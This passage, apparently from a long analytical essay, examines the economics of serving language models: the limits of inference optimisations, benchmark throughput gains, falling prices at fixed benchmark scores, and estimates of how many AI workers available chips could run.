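These figures can't simply be multiplied together, because several of the techniques save the same thing. In the version of the example with 64 key-value heads and five sessions, the chips read 140 GB of weights and 430 GB of cache at each step, or 570 GB in total. Going to 8 heads alone reduces this to 194 GB, a saving of 2.9×. Giving three quarters of the layers a form of attention that needs almost no cache would instead reduce it to 247 GB, a saving of 2.3×. The product of the two savings is 6.8×, but making both changes reduces the total only 3.7×, to 153 GB, because neither makes the weights any smaller.

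Batching and speculative decoding overlap in the same way, since both use idle arithmetic capacity. Losses in quality also add up. Rounding the weights, the cache or the intermediate results might lower a model's accuracy by less than 1%, but an operator who rounds all three has to accept the combined loss.

Each technique has a limit, because a chip can't be more than 100% busy and a number can't take up less than one bit. *Inference economics of language models* considers a company that serves Llama 3 70B on eight H100 chips at 70 tokens a second per user and uses 15% of the chips' arithmetic capacity. If the arithmetic per token stayed the same, even perfect software could increase that company's output to at most 6.7 times its current level.

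If developers could store the weights and the cache at one bit without losing quality, the example with 8 heads would hold about 940 sessions, 20 times as many as at 16 bits. At four bits it would hold 225, so a developer already using four bits could fit at most about four times as many sessions by going lower, and probably far fewer than that, because one-bit numbers lose so much information. Paged memory is even closer to its limit, which is using all of the memory.

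Byrnes doubts that tuning can drive exponential progress for long because of these limits. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, he still guesses that it can yield about a 3× gain many months after the first version, when the easy improvements are gone. The limits support his doubt as long as the model and the chips stay the same.

### One model on the same chips over time

In a public benchmark, Shan and colleagues tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro from the day of its release. On B200 chips running vLLM, with each user receiving 50 tokens a second, output rose from about 300,000 to nearly 500,000 tokens a second per megawatt in six weeks. The chips and their power use were the same, so the whole gain of about 1.7× came from software.

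Results on other chips varied widely. On the B300, a better way of running the experts tripled output in less than a week. On AMD's MI355X, output rose more than 100-fold in 26 days, but the chip had started at only one or two tokens a second per user, slower than people read. The gain was that large because the first version was so poor: AMD's engineers were replacing makeshift code. They also moved the experts from eight bits to four. Even the B200's smaller gain of 1.7×, if it recurred every six weeks, would compound to about 100× a year.

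MLPerf covers a longer period. Its "offline" test supplies all requests at once and measures total output. In its "server" test, requests arrive over time and the system has to meet limits on delay, which for DeepSeek-R1 are two seconds for the first token and 80 milliseconds for each later token. The table shows gains on GB300 chips, calculated from NVIDIA's results in three successive rounds.

| Test | September 2025 to April 2026, per chip | April to September 2026, 288 chips |
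|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, server | 2.77× | 1.30× |
| DeepSeek-R1, offline | 1.68× | 1.08× |
| Llama 3.1 405B, server | 1.52× | no result |
| Llama 3.1 405B, offline | 1.21× | no result |

The gains were largest for the newer, more complicated model and under strict limits on delay, where the software had the most room to improve. They were much smaller in the second half-year. The 8% offline gain may come entirely from linking four racks of chips more efficiently. In September, the 288 chips produced about 9,400 tokens a second each, slightly fewer than the 9,821 per chip that the best single-rack system reached in April. For bulk work with this model, most of the possible software gains seem to have come within the first six months.

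Some other tests improved more, and NVIDIA puts the largest software gain in the September round at 1.6×. Companies chose to submit all of these results after careful tuning. An ordinary operator may start with a less well-tuned system and have more to gain.

Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) describes a newer benchmark that comes closest to counting copies directly. It replays recorded work by coding agents and measures how many agents a system can run at once at 20, 60 or 180 tokens a second each. It allows cache reuse and speculative decoding but checks accuracy, so a company can't raise its count by making the model worse. Artificial Analysis notes that the best settings for DeepSeek-V4-Pro were improving almost daily in the weeks after the model's release.

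### What new models and chips add

Each new model or chip gives engineers something new to optimise. Part of NVIDIA's serving program had a fixed internal width of 4,096, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro needs 7,168. For more than a week after the model's release, the program ran it without crashing but produced corrupted output, until Shan and colleagues found and fixed the fault. Such work can bring large measured gains, but much of it only gets the new model running as well on the chip as the old one did.

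Other changes do raise the ceiling. The smaller cache in DeepSeek-V4 and the linear attention in Kimi K3 let the same chips hold more long sessions than the older designs could, however well tuned. Four-bit arithmetic removed another limit, but it needed chips with suitable circuits, so a growth forecast for a fixed stock of older chips can't include all of the gain.

The September 2026 MLPerf round included early results for NVIDIA's next chip, the VR200. On DeepSeek-R1, the VR200 produced about 1.75 times as many tokens as a GB300 in the offline test and 2.3 times as many in the server test. It draws 2,300 watts compared with the GB300's 1,400, according to Hardwareluxx's *MLPerf Inference v6.1*, so the offline gain per watt is only about 7%. The software for the new chip will no doubt improve, as it did for the GB300.

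Hardwareluxx puts the total gain from hardware and software since the MLPerf round of March 2024 at 5.58×, or about 2× a year. This must refer to an older model, because DeepSeek-R1 did not exist then. Since the figure includes better chips, serving software alone has probably added less than 2× a year for a fixed and well-tuned model. DeepSeek-R1 gained 1.7× to 2.8× in its first half-year on the GB300. That is a reasonable guide to the one-time gain possible for a new model on a new chip, but not to the yearly gain on the same chips.

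## What falling prices show

Smaller models, better serving software and shorter answers all make it cheaper to reach a given score, and prices reflect their combined effect. Prices are also public, unlike the sizes of most closed models. But better chips and thinner profit margins lower prices too, so a price trend gives only a rough first estimate of how many more copies the same chips can run.

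### Measuring the cost of a score

Companies charge by the token, usually with a higher price for the tokens a model writes than for those it reads. The price per token can mislead, because some models write far more than others. Suppose model A charges $2 per million tokens of output and writes 2,000 tokens to answer a science question, while model B charges $1 and writes 10,000. B's answer costs 1 cent, two and a half times as much as A's 0.4 cents, even though B charges half as much per token.

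Researchers calculate what each model costs to run on a whole benchmark by multiplying the number of tokens it uses by its prices. They then pick a score and find the cheapest model that reaches it at each date. The cost of that score stays flat until a company releases a cheaper model that does as well, or cuts the price of an existing one. Researchers repeat this for many scores and fit a line to the logarithms of the costs to estimate how fast costs fall on average.

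The method assumes a customer who switches to the cheapest adequate model as soon as it appears. Real customers switch less often and so save less, but the hypothetical customer is more useful for estimating what a stock of chips could do.

### Thirteen times cheaper each year

In *The plunging price of thought* (2026), Roodman and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI applied this method to five tests, with data from 2023 onwards. Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*, a Portuguese news article about the report, lists them as GPQA Diamond, OTIS Mock AIME (competition mathematics), the first three levels of FrontierMath, chess puzzles and a set called Mystery Game Puzzles. A summary by Roodman and Bye (2026), *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, gives these rates:

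| What they measured | Fall per quarter | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all five tests | 47% | 13× |
| Games and chess | 39–43% | 7× to 10× |
| Mathematics | 50–52% | 16× to 19× |
| A score that a model has only just reached | 66% | 75× |
| The same score two years later | 32% | 4.7× |

The main example is a score of 75% on GPQA Diamond, on a scale where pure guessing earns 0%. According to Pplware, that corresponds to 81.25% of answers correct. A version of OpenAI's o3 released in January 2025 could reach this score at an average cost of 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched it for 0.04 cents, about 725 times less. That is a price drop of roughly 80× a year, about six times the average rate, so the example is not typical.

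The drop from 66% to 32% in the last two rows of the table describes how cost reductions slow as each level of performance ages. Roodman and Bye count that age from when a model first reaches a score, whether that was in 2023 or 2026. On this reading, a score first reached today should still start out getting cheaper at about 75× a year. Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* misreads the drop as a sign that cost reductions are slowing across the industry, and suggests that more expensive energy and chips in 2026 could be a cause.

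If the rate of decline slows steadily over those two years, a newly reached score becomes about 37 times cheaper in its first year and about 9 times cheaper in its second, or 350 times cheaper in total. Applying the average rate of 13× to both years would give a total of 169 times. The average rate would understate the fall in price for new abilities and overstate it for old ones.

The slowdown is less certain than the average. Pplware notes that costs fell fastest at the start on only three of the five tests. Also, the data begin in 2023, and by September 2026 only scores that models had first achieved by about September 2024 were at least two years old. These scores tend to be easier to achieve, so some of the apparent effect of age could be due to difficulty.

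Roodman and Bye suggest, but haven't tested, that a company whose model is the first to reach a new level can charge extra until competitors catch up. If they're right, part of the initial 75× price decline comes from shrinking profit margins, and that part doesn't let the same chips run more copies.

Costs also don't fall steadily at the average rate. Tom's Hardware describes costs on GPQA Diamond as falling in bursts, with little change in between. On FrontierMath, costs barely moved between 2025 and 2026, then dropped sharply in the middle of the year. A rate measured on one test over a few months could therefore be far above or below the average.

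Most of the press coverage focused on Roodman and Emberson's comparison with other technologies. The halving times below are calculated from the yearly rates that Pplware quotes from the report.

| Technology | Period | Fall per year | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI at a fixed score | 2023–2026 | 13× | 3.2 months |
| DNA sequencing | 2001–2025 | 1.84× | 14 months |
| Computing | 1940–2001 | 1.51× | 20 months |
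| Lithium-ion batteries | 1991–2024 | 1.16× | 4.7 years |
| US household electricity | 1892–1973 | 1.05× | 14 years |

Roodman and Bye say the cost of AI is falling four times faster than that of DNA sequencing, meaning that it halves about four times as often. The comparison somewhat favors AI. An average over 24 or 81 years smooths out any short period of very rapid decline, while the AI figure covers only three years of a young industry, though Roodman and Bye think coarser evidence suggests the same rate since late 2021. The other rows also use market prices for fairly uniform products, such as a unit of electricity, while the AI figure measures the savings of a customer who constantly changes suppliers. These differences would have to have a very large effect to close a fourfold gap.

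### Faster falls for harder scores

Earlier studies show that how fast prices fall depends heavily on the task and the score to be matched. In 2025, Cottier, Snodin and colleagues at Epoch AI tracked the price of matching well-known models on six benchmarks and found falls of 9× to 900× a year. The price of equalling GPT-4 on PhD-level science questions fell 40× a year. The fastest falls all came in the most recent year, and the team doubted they would last.

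That study compared prices per token, which makes a reasoning model that writes thousands of tokens before it answers look much cheaper than it is. The same problem affects a widely quoted figure from Stanford's AI Index, which PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price* repeats. By that figure, the price of a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell from $20 to $0.07 per million tokens between November 2022 and October 2024, or about 19× a year.

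*Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) measured the expected cost of a correct answer, which is the cost of an attempt divided by the chance that it succeeds. If an attempt costs 1 cent and the model is right a quarter of the time, a correct answer costs 4 cents. By this measure, costs fell 24.5× a year on MATH 500, a set of school competition problems, but only 3.23× a year on the harder AIME 2024. This is the reverse of the usual pattern, in which harder targets get cheaper faster. Erol and colleagues credit most of the savings to new models, and found that asking a model the same question several times and taking a majority vote rarely justified its cost.

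*The Price of Progress* clearly shows the usual pattern. Gundlach and colleagues grouped models by their scores on GPQA Diamond and found that the cost of the highest band fell by a factor of 31 a year, compared with 1.7 for the lowest. They suggest that distillation and mixture-of-experts designs may have helped the stronger models more. Roodman and Bye's explanation for young scores would also fit, since the highest band is the newest.

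### From price to efficiency

The same paper makes the most careful attempt to work out how much of the fall in prices comes from better methods. The latest version, from March 2026, covers April 2024 to November 2025. Gundlach and colleagues recovered old prices from archived copies of Artificial Analysis's website, took the lowest price on offer for each model, and combined it with Epoch AI's counts of the tokens each model used on three tests. They then fitted this equation:

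ln(cost) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(score) + β₂ × t

Cost is the price of running the whole test once, and t is the date in years. The logit, ln(score / (1 − score)), stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, where a few extra points are hard to gain. β₁ is how much more a better score costs, and β₂ is the yearly change in cost at a constant score. For example, a β₂ of −1.67 means the cost falls by a factor of e^1.67, or 5.3, each year.

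The main analysis included only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and cost. Among these models, costs fell 5.3× a year on GPQA Diamond and 11.7× on OTIS Mock AIME. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests fixing software bugs, they fell 4.7× a year, but with only 13 data points the 90% interval runs from 0.7× to 32×, so costs may have risen. The abstract summarises these results as 5× to 10× a year.

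To estimate how much of the fall in price came from better methods, the researchers first restricted the data to open models. Anyone with suitable chips can serve an open model and undercut an expensive rival, so its price should stay close to the cost of running it. They then divided the fall in price by the improvement in chips.

| Step | GPQA Diamond | OTIS Mock AIME |
|---|---|---|
| All models | 5.3× | 11.7× |
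| Open models only | 4.6× | 4.7× |
| Open models, divided by 1.43 for better chips | 3.2× | 3.3× |

They estimate that algorithmic efficiency in running models improves about 3× a year. The 90% intervals are 1.5× to 6.8× for science and 1.4× to 7.9× for mathematics.

The factor of 1.43 seems to be a mistake. Gundlach and colleagues say the cost of a given amount of chip performance falls by 30% a year, and 1 divided by 0.7 is 1.43. But the title of the Epoch AI study they cite gives a 30% yearly rise in performance per dollar, which is a factor of 1.3. Dividing by 1.3 raises the estimates to 3.5× and 3.6×, too small a change to alter the headline finding. Epoch AI's more recent figure is 49% a year, and dividing by 1.49 lowers both estimates to 3.1×.

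A bigger uncertainty is that performance per dollar usually measures arithmetic, not capacity for running models. If the amount of inference that providers' chips could run per dollar doubled each year, only 2.3× would remain for everything else.

Restricting the analysis to open models matters little on GPQA Diamond, where the rate for all models is 1.15 times the rate for open models, but a lot on OTIS Mock AIME, where it is 2.5 times. Gundlach and colleagues attribute the gap between closed and open models to competition, which forces sellers of closed models to accept thinner margins. But a company charges the same price per token for maths and science questions, so thinner margins should affect both tests about equally. More likely, closed models improved at mathematics in particular, or the gap is noise, since the intervals overlap widely. This doesn't affect the open-model estimates,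 but it makes the paper's split between competition and technology doubtful.

Which models are included affects the result far more than the adjustment for chips does. Among all open models, including those that an earlier model had already beaten, costs fell only 1.2× a year on GPQA Diamond and 2.7× on OTIS Mock AIME. Dividing the GPQA figure by the hardware factor gives less than 1, which would mean that methods got worse. Gundlach and colleagues have good reason to prefer the restricted set, because a sensible customer would ignore a model that is worse and more expensive than an older one.

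But their filter probably exaggerates the trend. If companies kept releasing a mix of efficient and wasteful models and nothing ever improved, the sample would include some of the wasteful models in the first months, because no earlier model had beaten them yet. Later, the filter would remove nearly all of them. The average cost of a given score in the sample would fall, even though the best available cost had not changed. An analysis that compared only the cheapest model at each date would avoid this.

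The paper also supports its figure of 3× a year by citing a study of energy use, by Saad-Falcon and colleagues. That study found a gain of 3.1× between 2023 and 2025, after accounting for hardware, which is only about 1.8× a year.

So 3× a year is a fair central estimate for the cheapest open models in 2024 and 2025, though it is more likely too high than too low. The estimate is for growth in work done per chip, which is not quite the same as growth in copies per chip, because shorter answers lower the cost of a question mainly by letting each copy finish sooner.

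### A price index for the whole market

Economists who measure inflation face a similar problem with computers, which get better every year while their prices stay about the same. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) applies the economists' methods to AI, using 21,024 list prices for 3,208 models and a capability scale built from 4,605 benchmark scores.

The simplest index follows the price of each existing model from month to month. Between January 2025 and July 2026 it fell by only 7% a year, because companies seldom cut the price of a model once it is on sale and instead release a better one at a similar price. Zhu therefore also used a "hedonic" index, which estimates how price varies with capability each month and uses this to track the price of the same capability over time. That index fell about 40% a year, or by a factor of 1.7, with a 95% interval of 10% to 59%. All of the decline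 came from new models with greater capability, since the average price of the models on sale rose slightly.

Several things could explain why 1.7× is so much lower than 13×. One is that Zhu measures the general level of prices, while Roodman and Emberson follow the cheapest model, but this explains only a little of the gap. The lowest price fell just 1.6× a year among models above the median capability of January 2025, and 2.3× among models that would have been in the top quarter then.

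The unit probably matters more, because Zhu's index uses the price per token and so misses any saving from shorter answers, which can be very large. The starting points also differ. Performance near the median in January 2025 was already old and cheap, whereas the o3 example starts with a leading reasoning model at its most expensive.

Zhu also tried to build an index of the price per task, but there was too little data to tell whether the price had risen or fallen. Artificial Analysis had measured token use only once, in the summer of 2026, and the index included only 14 of the 87 models that set the lowest costs in Epoch AI's data. Zhu withdrew a result about cost per task from an earlier version of the paper. This source therefore neither supports nor contradicts the 13× figure.

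Zhu's index did not fall from January to July 2026, which suggests caution about the near future. Nearly all of the decline came in 2025, half of it in two months when cheap new models arrived. But this could easily be a pause, because seven months is a short time for a trend that moves in steps, and Roodman and Emberson find large falls in cost per question during 2026.

### Reasoning models and the cost of thinking

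Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, has argued that reinforcement learning, the latest way of improving AI, will make it persistently expensive to run. In this stage of training, a model attempts many problems and the developer rewards the attempts that succeed. According to Jean-Stanislas Denain's summary for Epoch AI, Ord claims that reinforcement learning mostly helps by teaching models to use longer chains of reasoning well, so its benefits appear only when the model writes more tokens. Ord also claims that reinforcement learning uses computation very inefficiently compared with letting a model think for longer.

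For the second claim, Ord used a chart that OpenAI published with its first reasoning model, o1. When the model used 100 times more computation to answer, its score on a mathematics contest rose from about 20% to about 80%. When OpenAI used 100 times more computation for reinforcement learning, the score rose from about 33% to about 66%, a gain roughly half as large. Matching the first gain would take two such steps, or 100 × 100 = 10,000 times more training computation.

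Companies pay for training once and can spread that cost over all their customers, but they pay for reasoning every time someone asks a question. If progress depends on longer reasoning, each new ability comes with a cost per question that won't fall as the number of customers grows.

Denain accepts much of this but disputes that the burden lasts. Ord looked at models that were the best available when they came out, so he did not see how the cost of the same ability changed afterwards. That cost falls as smaller models learn to imitate the reasoning of larger ones, serving software improves, chips get cheaper, and developers train models to reason more concisely. Denain's example is FrontierMath, where the cost of the same score fell about threefold in the eight months between o4-mini and GPT-5.2, or about 5× a year.

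Denain's overall estimate is that the cost of the same job falls very roughly 5× to 10× a year. He imagines an AI that can copy the web interface of a complex economic model for $50,000. If costs fell 10× a year, the same job would cost $5,000 after one year and $500 after two. At 5× a year, it would cost $10,000 after one year and $2,000 after two.

He is also sceptical of the 10,000 figure. OpenAI's chart had no numbers on its horizontal axis, and Ord had to read the slopes from a few points. Better training methods can also change the slope. In one study that Denain cites, an improved method gained more than twice as much from each increase in computation as an older one, though at a much smaller scale than o1.

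The evidence clearly favours Denain on the cost of a fixed ability, which fell several-fold a year in every study that counts tokens and follows the cheapest models. But Ord's description fits the leading models quite well. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the best model on their three tests rose between 3× and 18× a year, though each trend rests on only five to seven models. On GPQA Diamond, scores improved about half as fast once the team held costs constant. The cost of a fixed ability can fall while the cost of running the best model rises. If the price of a given amount of reasoning falls 10× but the next improvement takes 100 times as much reasoning, the best model costs ten times as much to run.

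Denain's reply therefore supports the idea that the same chips can run many more copies of today's models in a year or two, but not that they can run more copies of the best models available then.

### Margins and subsidies

The price a company charges may be far from what the computation costs. MIRI's *Observations About LLM Inference Pricing* (2025) found that providers often charged prices that differed tenfold for the same model, and estimated that many closed models sold at a substantial mark-up. Some of the difference between providers may come from the trade-off between batch size and speed.

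Mark-ups can shrink quickly when competition increases. PYMNTS reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all cut or froze their prices within six weeks in the summer of 2026. Outsiders can't tell how much of such a cut comes from lower serving costs and how much from a smaller mark-up.

Subsidies distort prices in the same direction. In a comment on the summary by Roodman and Bye, a reader, Nils Lehr, points out that investors have let AI companies run at large losses, and expects the curve would be much flatter if prices included those losses. He may be right about the direction, but a company's total losses also include the cost of training its next models, and only a loss on inference would make the price of running a model artificially low.

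Margins and subsidies can explain only so much of the fall in prices, because a company can give up its profit only once. In an extreme case, a company might first sell a given level of performance at ten times its running cost, and two years later at half the running cost. The price would fall 20-fold without any gain in efficiency. But the rates above imply that the price of a new score falls about 350-fold in its first two years, which leaves another factor of 17.5, or 4.2× a year. Dividing by 1.49 to account for better chips leaves 2.8× a year.

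That is close to the estimate from open models, although the numbers in the example are invented. The limit is much less helpful over shorter periods, because a 20-fold change in margins could account for a whole year's fall in the price of a new score and leave little for better methods to explain.

### Test scores and useful work

Margins affect prices, and tuning models to benchmarks can distort their scores. A small model tuned to a test appears to match an older model's ability at a fraction of the price. Denain suspects this explains some of the fast price declines, because models trained to imitate larger ones do unusually well on benchmarks and tend to be more brittle on other tasks.

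Tom's Hardware reports that, in Epoch AI's own data, costs fell more slowly on tests with random elements, which are harder to prepare for, than on other tests. Developers tuning their models to the tests could explain this. But developers have also put much more effort into mathematics, where models can check their answers during training, than into obscure puzzles, so costs would probably fall more slowly on such puzzles even without tuning.

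Zhu's audit shows how sensitive a price trend can be to a few doubtful benchmarks. Six of the ten benchmarks that link older models to newer ones behaved differently for models of different years, as they would if some models had seen the questions in training. When Zhu removed those six, the ranking of the models barely changed (a correlation of 0.998), but on one version of the calculation the estimated yearly fall in price shrank from 2.4× to 1.5×. A price index depends on how much better one model is than another, and those gaps can change even when the ranking doesn't.

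Even an accurate score covers only part of most jobs. A second reader of Roodman and Bye's summary argues that the price of finished work includes failed attempts, software that checks the results and a person who approves them, and that this total price probably falls much more slowly than 13× a year. If a model's share of a $10 task drops from $5 to almost nothing, the task still costs about $5. This matters for counting AI workers because a cheap copy may need as much supervision as an expensive one.

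The price of some tasks hasn't fallen, because no cheap model can do them yet. GPT-5.6 Luna matched o3's score on multiple-choice science questions, but that doesn't show that it can replace o3 on a week-long programming task. Denain thinks models below a certain size probably can't be strong general agents, however well developers train them. If so, the price of work that requires such agents would fall quickly until models approached that size, and then only as fast as chips and serving software improved.

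## Counts of how many AI workers the chips could run

A falling price gives a rate of growth, but a forecast of an AI workforce also needs a number to start from. Most attempts to find one use some version of the same sum:

AI workers = usable chips × output per chip ÷ output that matches one worker

An AI worker here means enough computing capacity to do as much as one full-time person on the tasks the model can do, which may be only part of any real job. Usable chips are those a company has left for running models after setting some aside for training and experiments. Output per chip depends on the model, the serving software and the speed each user gets. Outsiders can estimate the number of usable chips and the output per chip from sales records and benchmarks. The number of tokens a worker needs is much harder to estimate, because nobody knows how many tokens it takes to do an afternoon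 of an accountant's work. If a worker needs ten times as many tokens as a forecaster assumed, the same chips provide a tenth as many workers.

### OpenAI's chips in 2025

In Epoch AI's October 2025 article *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy*, Denain, Ho and Sevilla apply this calculation to OpenAI. They start from the company's roughly 1.1 million H100-equivalents. (Nvidia's H100 is the usual unit for counting AI chips, so a chip with twice its arithmetic speed counts as two.) About 44% of OpenAI's chips, or 480,000, run models, and the rest do training and experiments. Chips running models use 5% to 30% of their peak speed, so together they perform about 10²⁵ FLOP a day. Denain and colleagues guess that GPT-5 has 50 to 300 billion active parameters. At two operations per active parameter, each token takes 100 to 600 billion FLOP, so OpenAI could produce roughly 10 to 100 trillion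 tokens a day.

Usage data lead to a similar estimate. ChatGPT probably handled about 4 billion messages a day, at perhaps 4,000 tokens each, and business customers added about a quarter to that, for a total of about 20 trillion tokens a day. The final calculation combines both approaches and has a median of 19 trillion.

The article also compares this with the 980 trillion tokens that Google's models processed in a month, but that figure may include text the models only read, which can be most of the total. Tom's Hardware's *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode* reports that more than 85% of agents' tokens on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, came from cached prompts, which the models had already read.

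Epoch AI estimates the last term in two ways. The first assumes that people think at about 380 words a minute, or 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. The second uses METR's software tasks, on which GPT-5 typically needed 100,000 to 1 million tokens to do what takes a person an hour, or 800,000 to 8 million tokens for an eight-hour day.

*How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026), from the personal website 01.me, gives a third conversion. It allows each worker 57.6 million output tokens in a 160-hour month, which is 100 a second, or 2.9 million in an eight-hour day. The table applies all three conversions to the same 19 trillion tokens.

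| Basis for one worker | Tokens a day | AI workers |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of human thought | 240,000 | 80 million |
| METR tasks, low end | 800,000 | 24 million |
| 100 tokens a second | 2.9 million | 6.6 million |
| METR tasks, high end | 8 million | 2.4 million |

The last term alone changes the result 33-fold. The article combines the first conversion with METR's and gets a median of 7 million workers, with a 90% interval of 400,000 to about 300 million.

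The subtitle of Denain and colleagues' article refers to "tens of millions" of workers, but their median is 7 million. They also write that a count based on the computing power of the human brain, about 100,000 workers, is 500 times smaller than their own. That ratio implies an estimate of 50 million, whereas 7 million is only 70 times larger. Both phrases may be left over from an earlier draft. The 7 million is the better figure to quote, though the interval easily includes tens of millions.

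01.me counts 6.8 million AI workers worldwide in early 2026, slightly fewer than Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI alone a few months earlier. Using human thinking speed as the conversion would raise the count to about 82 million.

The conversion from tokens to workers depends on the job. GPT-5 uses far fewer tokens to translate text than a person's thinking time would suggest, but several times more on METR's tasks. The same chips could therefore run many more AI translators than AI programmers.

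### Every chip through 2027

A year later, Li and Bye (2026) counted hours instead of tokens in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*. They also counted chips differently, using the supply of high-bandwidth memory. AI chips need this fast, scarce memory beside the processor, so its supply limits how many chips manufacturers can make. Li and Bye worked out how many GB300-equivalents the projected memory shipments from 2025 through 2027 would allow, then multiplied by the number of agents each GB300 can run at once. They count each continuously running session as one agent, and have in mind the kind of model that powers Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex.

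An agent that never stops works 168 hours a week, the same as 4.2 people working 40-hour weeks. On this basis, the chips could supply the hours of 140 million to 700 million full-time employees, which is equivalent to about 33 million to 170 million agents running at once. The United States has about 100 million knowledge workers.

This method assumes that an hour of an agent's time is worth an hour of a person's. METR's figures allow a rough test. At 50 tokens a second, an agent writes 180,000 tokens an hour. If an agent needs 100,000 to 1 million tokens to do an hour of human programming, an agent-hour is worth between 11 minutes and 1.8 hours of a programmer's time. The range of 140 to 700 million workers would then widen to between 25 million and 1.3 billion. METR's figures come from GPT-5, and newer models may need fewer tokens.

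The count is also based on every chip running agents, with none left for training or experiments. Li and Bye warn that slow data centre construction could delay bringing the chips online. In a separate estimate of revenue, they assume that only 20% of the computing power serves paying customers. That 20% would supply as many hours of work as 28 million to 140 million workers.

Li and Bye also applied serving benchmarks for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a cheaper open model, to the same chips and got about 1.9 billion agents at once, which would work as many hours as 8 billion full-time workers. That is 11 to 58 times as many agents as with frontier models. The gap is surprisingly wide given that open models trailed the closed frontier by only about four months on average in 2026. Even if costs fell 13× a year, as prices have, four months would explain only a 2.4× difference.

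Closed frontier models may be far larger than DeepSeek's, or the open models may look better on benchmarks than they are. Session length could matter as much. NVIDIA says requests in AA-AgentPerf, the benchmark that counts DeepSeek agents directly, average about 27,000 tokens. Many real agents use several times that, and each session's attention cache grows with its length. If Li and Bye's benchmarks used similarly short sessions, the 1.9 billion figure is too high for agents on long jobs.

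Li and Bye also ask whether anyone would pay for so many agents. If the leading developers' revenue keeps growing fivefold a year, it will reach about $1 trillion a year by the end of 2027. But selling 20% of the computing power at current prices would bring in $2.6 trillion to $5.3 trillion. Unless demand grows faster than it has so far, some of the capacity will go unsold.

A reader of the article, Duane McMullen, objects that prices won't stay at their current level. The objection is reasonable, but how much it matters depends on why prices fall. If prices halve because better software lets each chip produce twice as many tokens, the chip's revenue needn't change. If they fall only because sellers accept thinner margins, revenue falls with them. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026) finds that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them,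 so too little demand doesn't seem to be a problem for now.

### A million fast copies

*AI 2027* is a scenario in which AI overtakes human researchers by the end of 2027. Its supplement on computing power, *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), projects that one leading company will run about a million copies of a superintelligent model by then, each at 50 times the speed of human thought. The copies would use 6% of the company's computing power. A more detailed table in the supplement lists 600,000 copies at 430 tokens a second for the last quarter of 2027, which is closer to 30 times human speed on Dean's scale.

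Dean assumes the world will have 100 million H100-equivalents by then, of which the leading company uses 15% to 20%. Running AI researchers takes 6% of that share, or about 1 million H100-equivalents, and experiments take 35%. Dean thinks more researchers would be of little use without the computing power to test their ideas. The supplement calls its forecast of chip production informed but its split between uses a best guess.

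Dean calculates the number of copies from how many sessions fit in memory, using a hypothetical in-house inference chip with 17.8 terabytes of memory. For early 2027, Dean assumes a model with 10 trillion parameters, which take up 5 terabytes at four bits each. Other uses take 1.8 terabytes, leaving 11 terabytes for the attention cache. A session of 20,000 tokens needs 25 gigabytes, so each chip fits 440 sessions, and 1,000 chips can run 440,000 copies at 45 tokens a second each.

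The company could instead spread each instance of the model over ten chips and serve only ten sessions on it. The same 1,000 chips would then run 1,000 copies at 1,350 tokens a second. Each copy would be 30 times faster, but there would be only 1/440 as many. Dean expects the company to choose something in between.

A count of copies at such speeds isn't comparable with a count of workers. At 430 tokens a second, 600,000 copies would write about 22 trillion tokens a day, slightly more than Epoch AI's estimate for all of OpenAI in 2025. By Epoch AI's conversion, they would do the work of about 8 million people. But a fast copy can finish in a day a long chain of reasoning that would take a person a month, which 30 slower copies working in parallel can't always do.

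The evidence so far fits Dean's chip forecast fairly well. Dean expected 18 million H100-equivalents worldwide by the end of 2025, and The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reports more than 15 million in January 2026. Growth has been somewhat faster than the 2.25× a year that Dean assumed. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* puts it at about 3.3× a year since 2022, and Jason Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* puts it at 2.6× for the year to mid-2026. Two more years at 2.6× would bring 15 million to about 100 million, which is Dean's figure for the end of 2027.

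Spending is also close to the forecast. Dean expected the leading company's computing to cost $30 billion to $40 billion in 2026, depending on which of the supplement's tables one uses. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure as nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or close to $40 billion a year. Anthropic's spending is growing 4× a year and OpenAI's 3×, both faster than the roughly 2.5× a year Dean projected.

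Dean's assumption about session length has proved less accurate. In SemiAnalysis' recorded programming sessions, the median input is 140,000 tokens, seven times Dean's 20,000. With sessions that long, the chips could run about 63,000 copies instead of 440,000. Newer attention designs shrink the cache and could recover much of the loss. Dean's model sizes may also be too large, which would make his count too low. Epoch AI guesses that GPT-5 has at most 300 billion active parameters, far below 10 trillion, although the two figures measure size differently and frontier models may have grown since.

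The count for the end of 2027 depends even more on the model's size. Dean has the best model shrink from 10 trillion to 2 trillion parameters during the year while its ability rises from that of a typical human researcher to far beyond any human's. That requires AI researchers to speed up progress in algorithms enormously. Without this speed-up, the chips might still exist, but they could not run anywhere near a million superintelligent copies.

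The three counts look very different, mainly because they cover different numbers of chips. The table puts them on a common scale, using 100 million H100-equivalents for the chips in Li and Bye's count and Epoch AI's conversion from tokens to workers for Dean's copies.

| Count | Chips (H100-equivalents) | Full-time workers | Workers per H100-equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denain and colleagues: OpenAI, 2025 | 480,000 | 7 million | 15 |
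| Li and Bye: all chips through 2027, frontier models | about 100 million | 140–700 million | 1.4 to 7 |
| Dean: 6% of one company, late 2027 | 1 million | about 8 million | 8 |

All three estimates fall between about 1 and 15 workers per H100-equivalent. They agree more closely than one might expect, since the methods count different things (tokens, hours and memory), though some of the agreement may be luck. The estimates also assume different models, from GPT-5 to a hypothetical superintelligence.

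### How fast the chips' capacity grows

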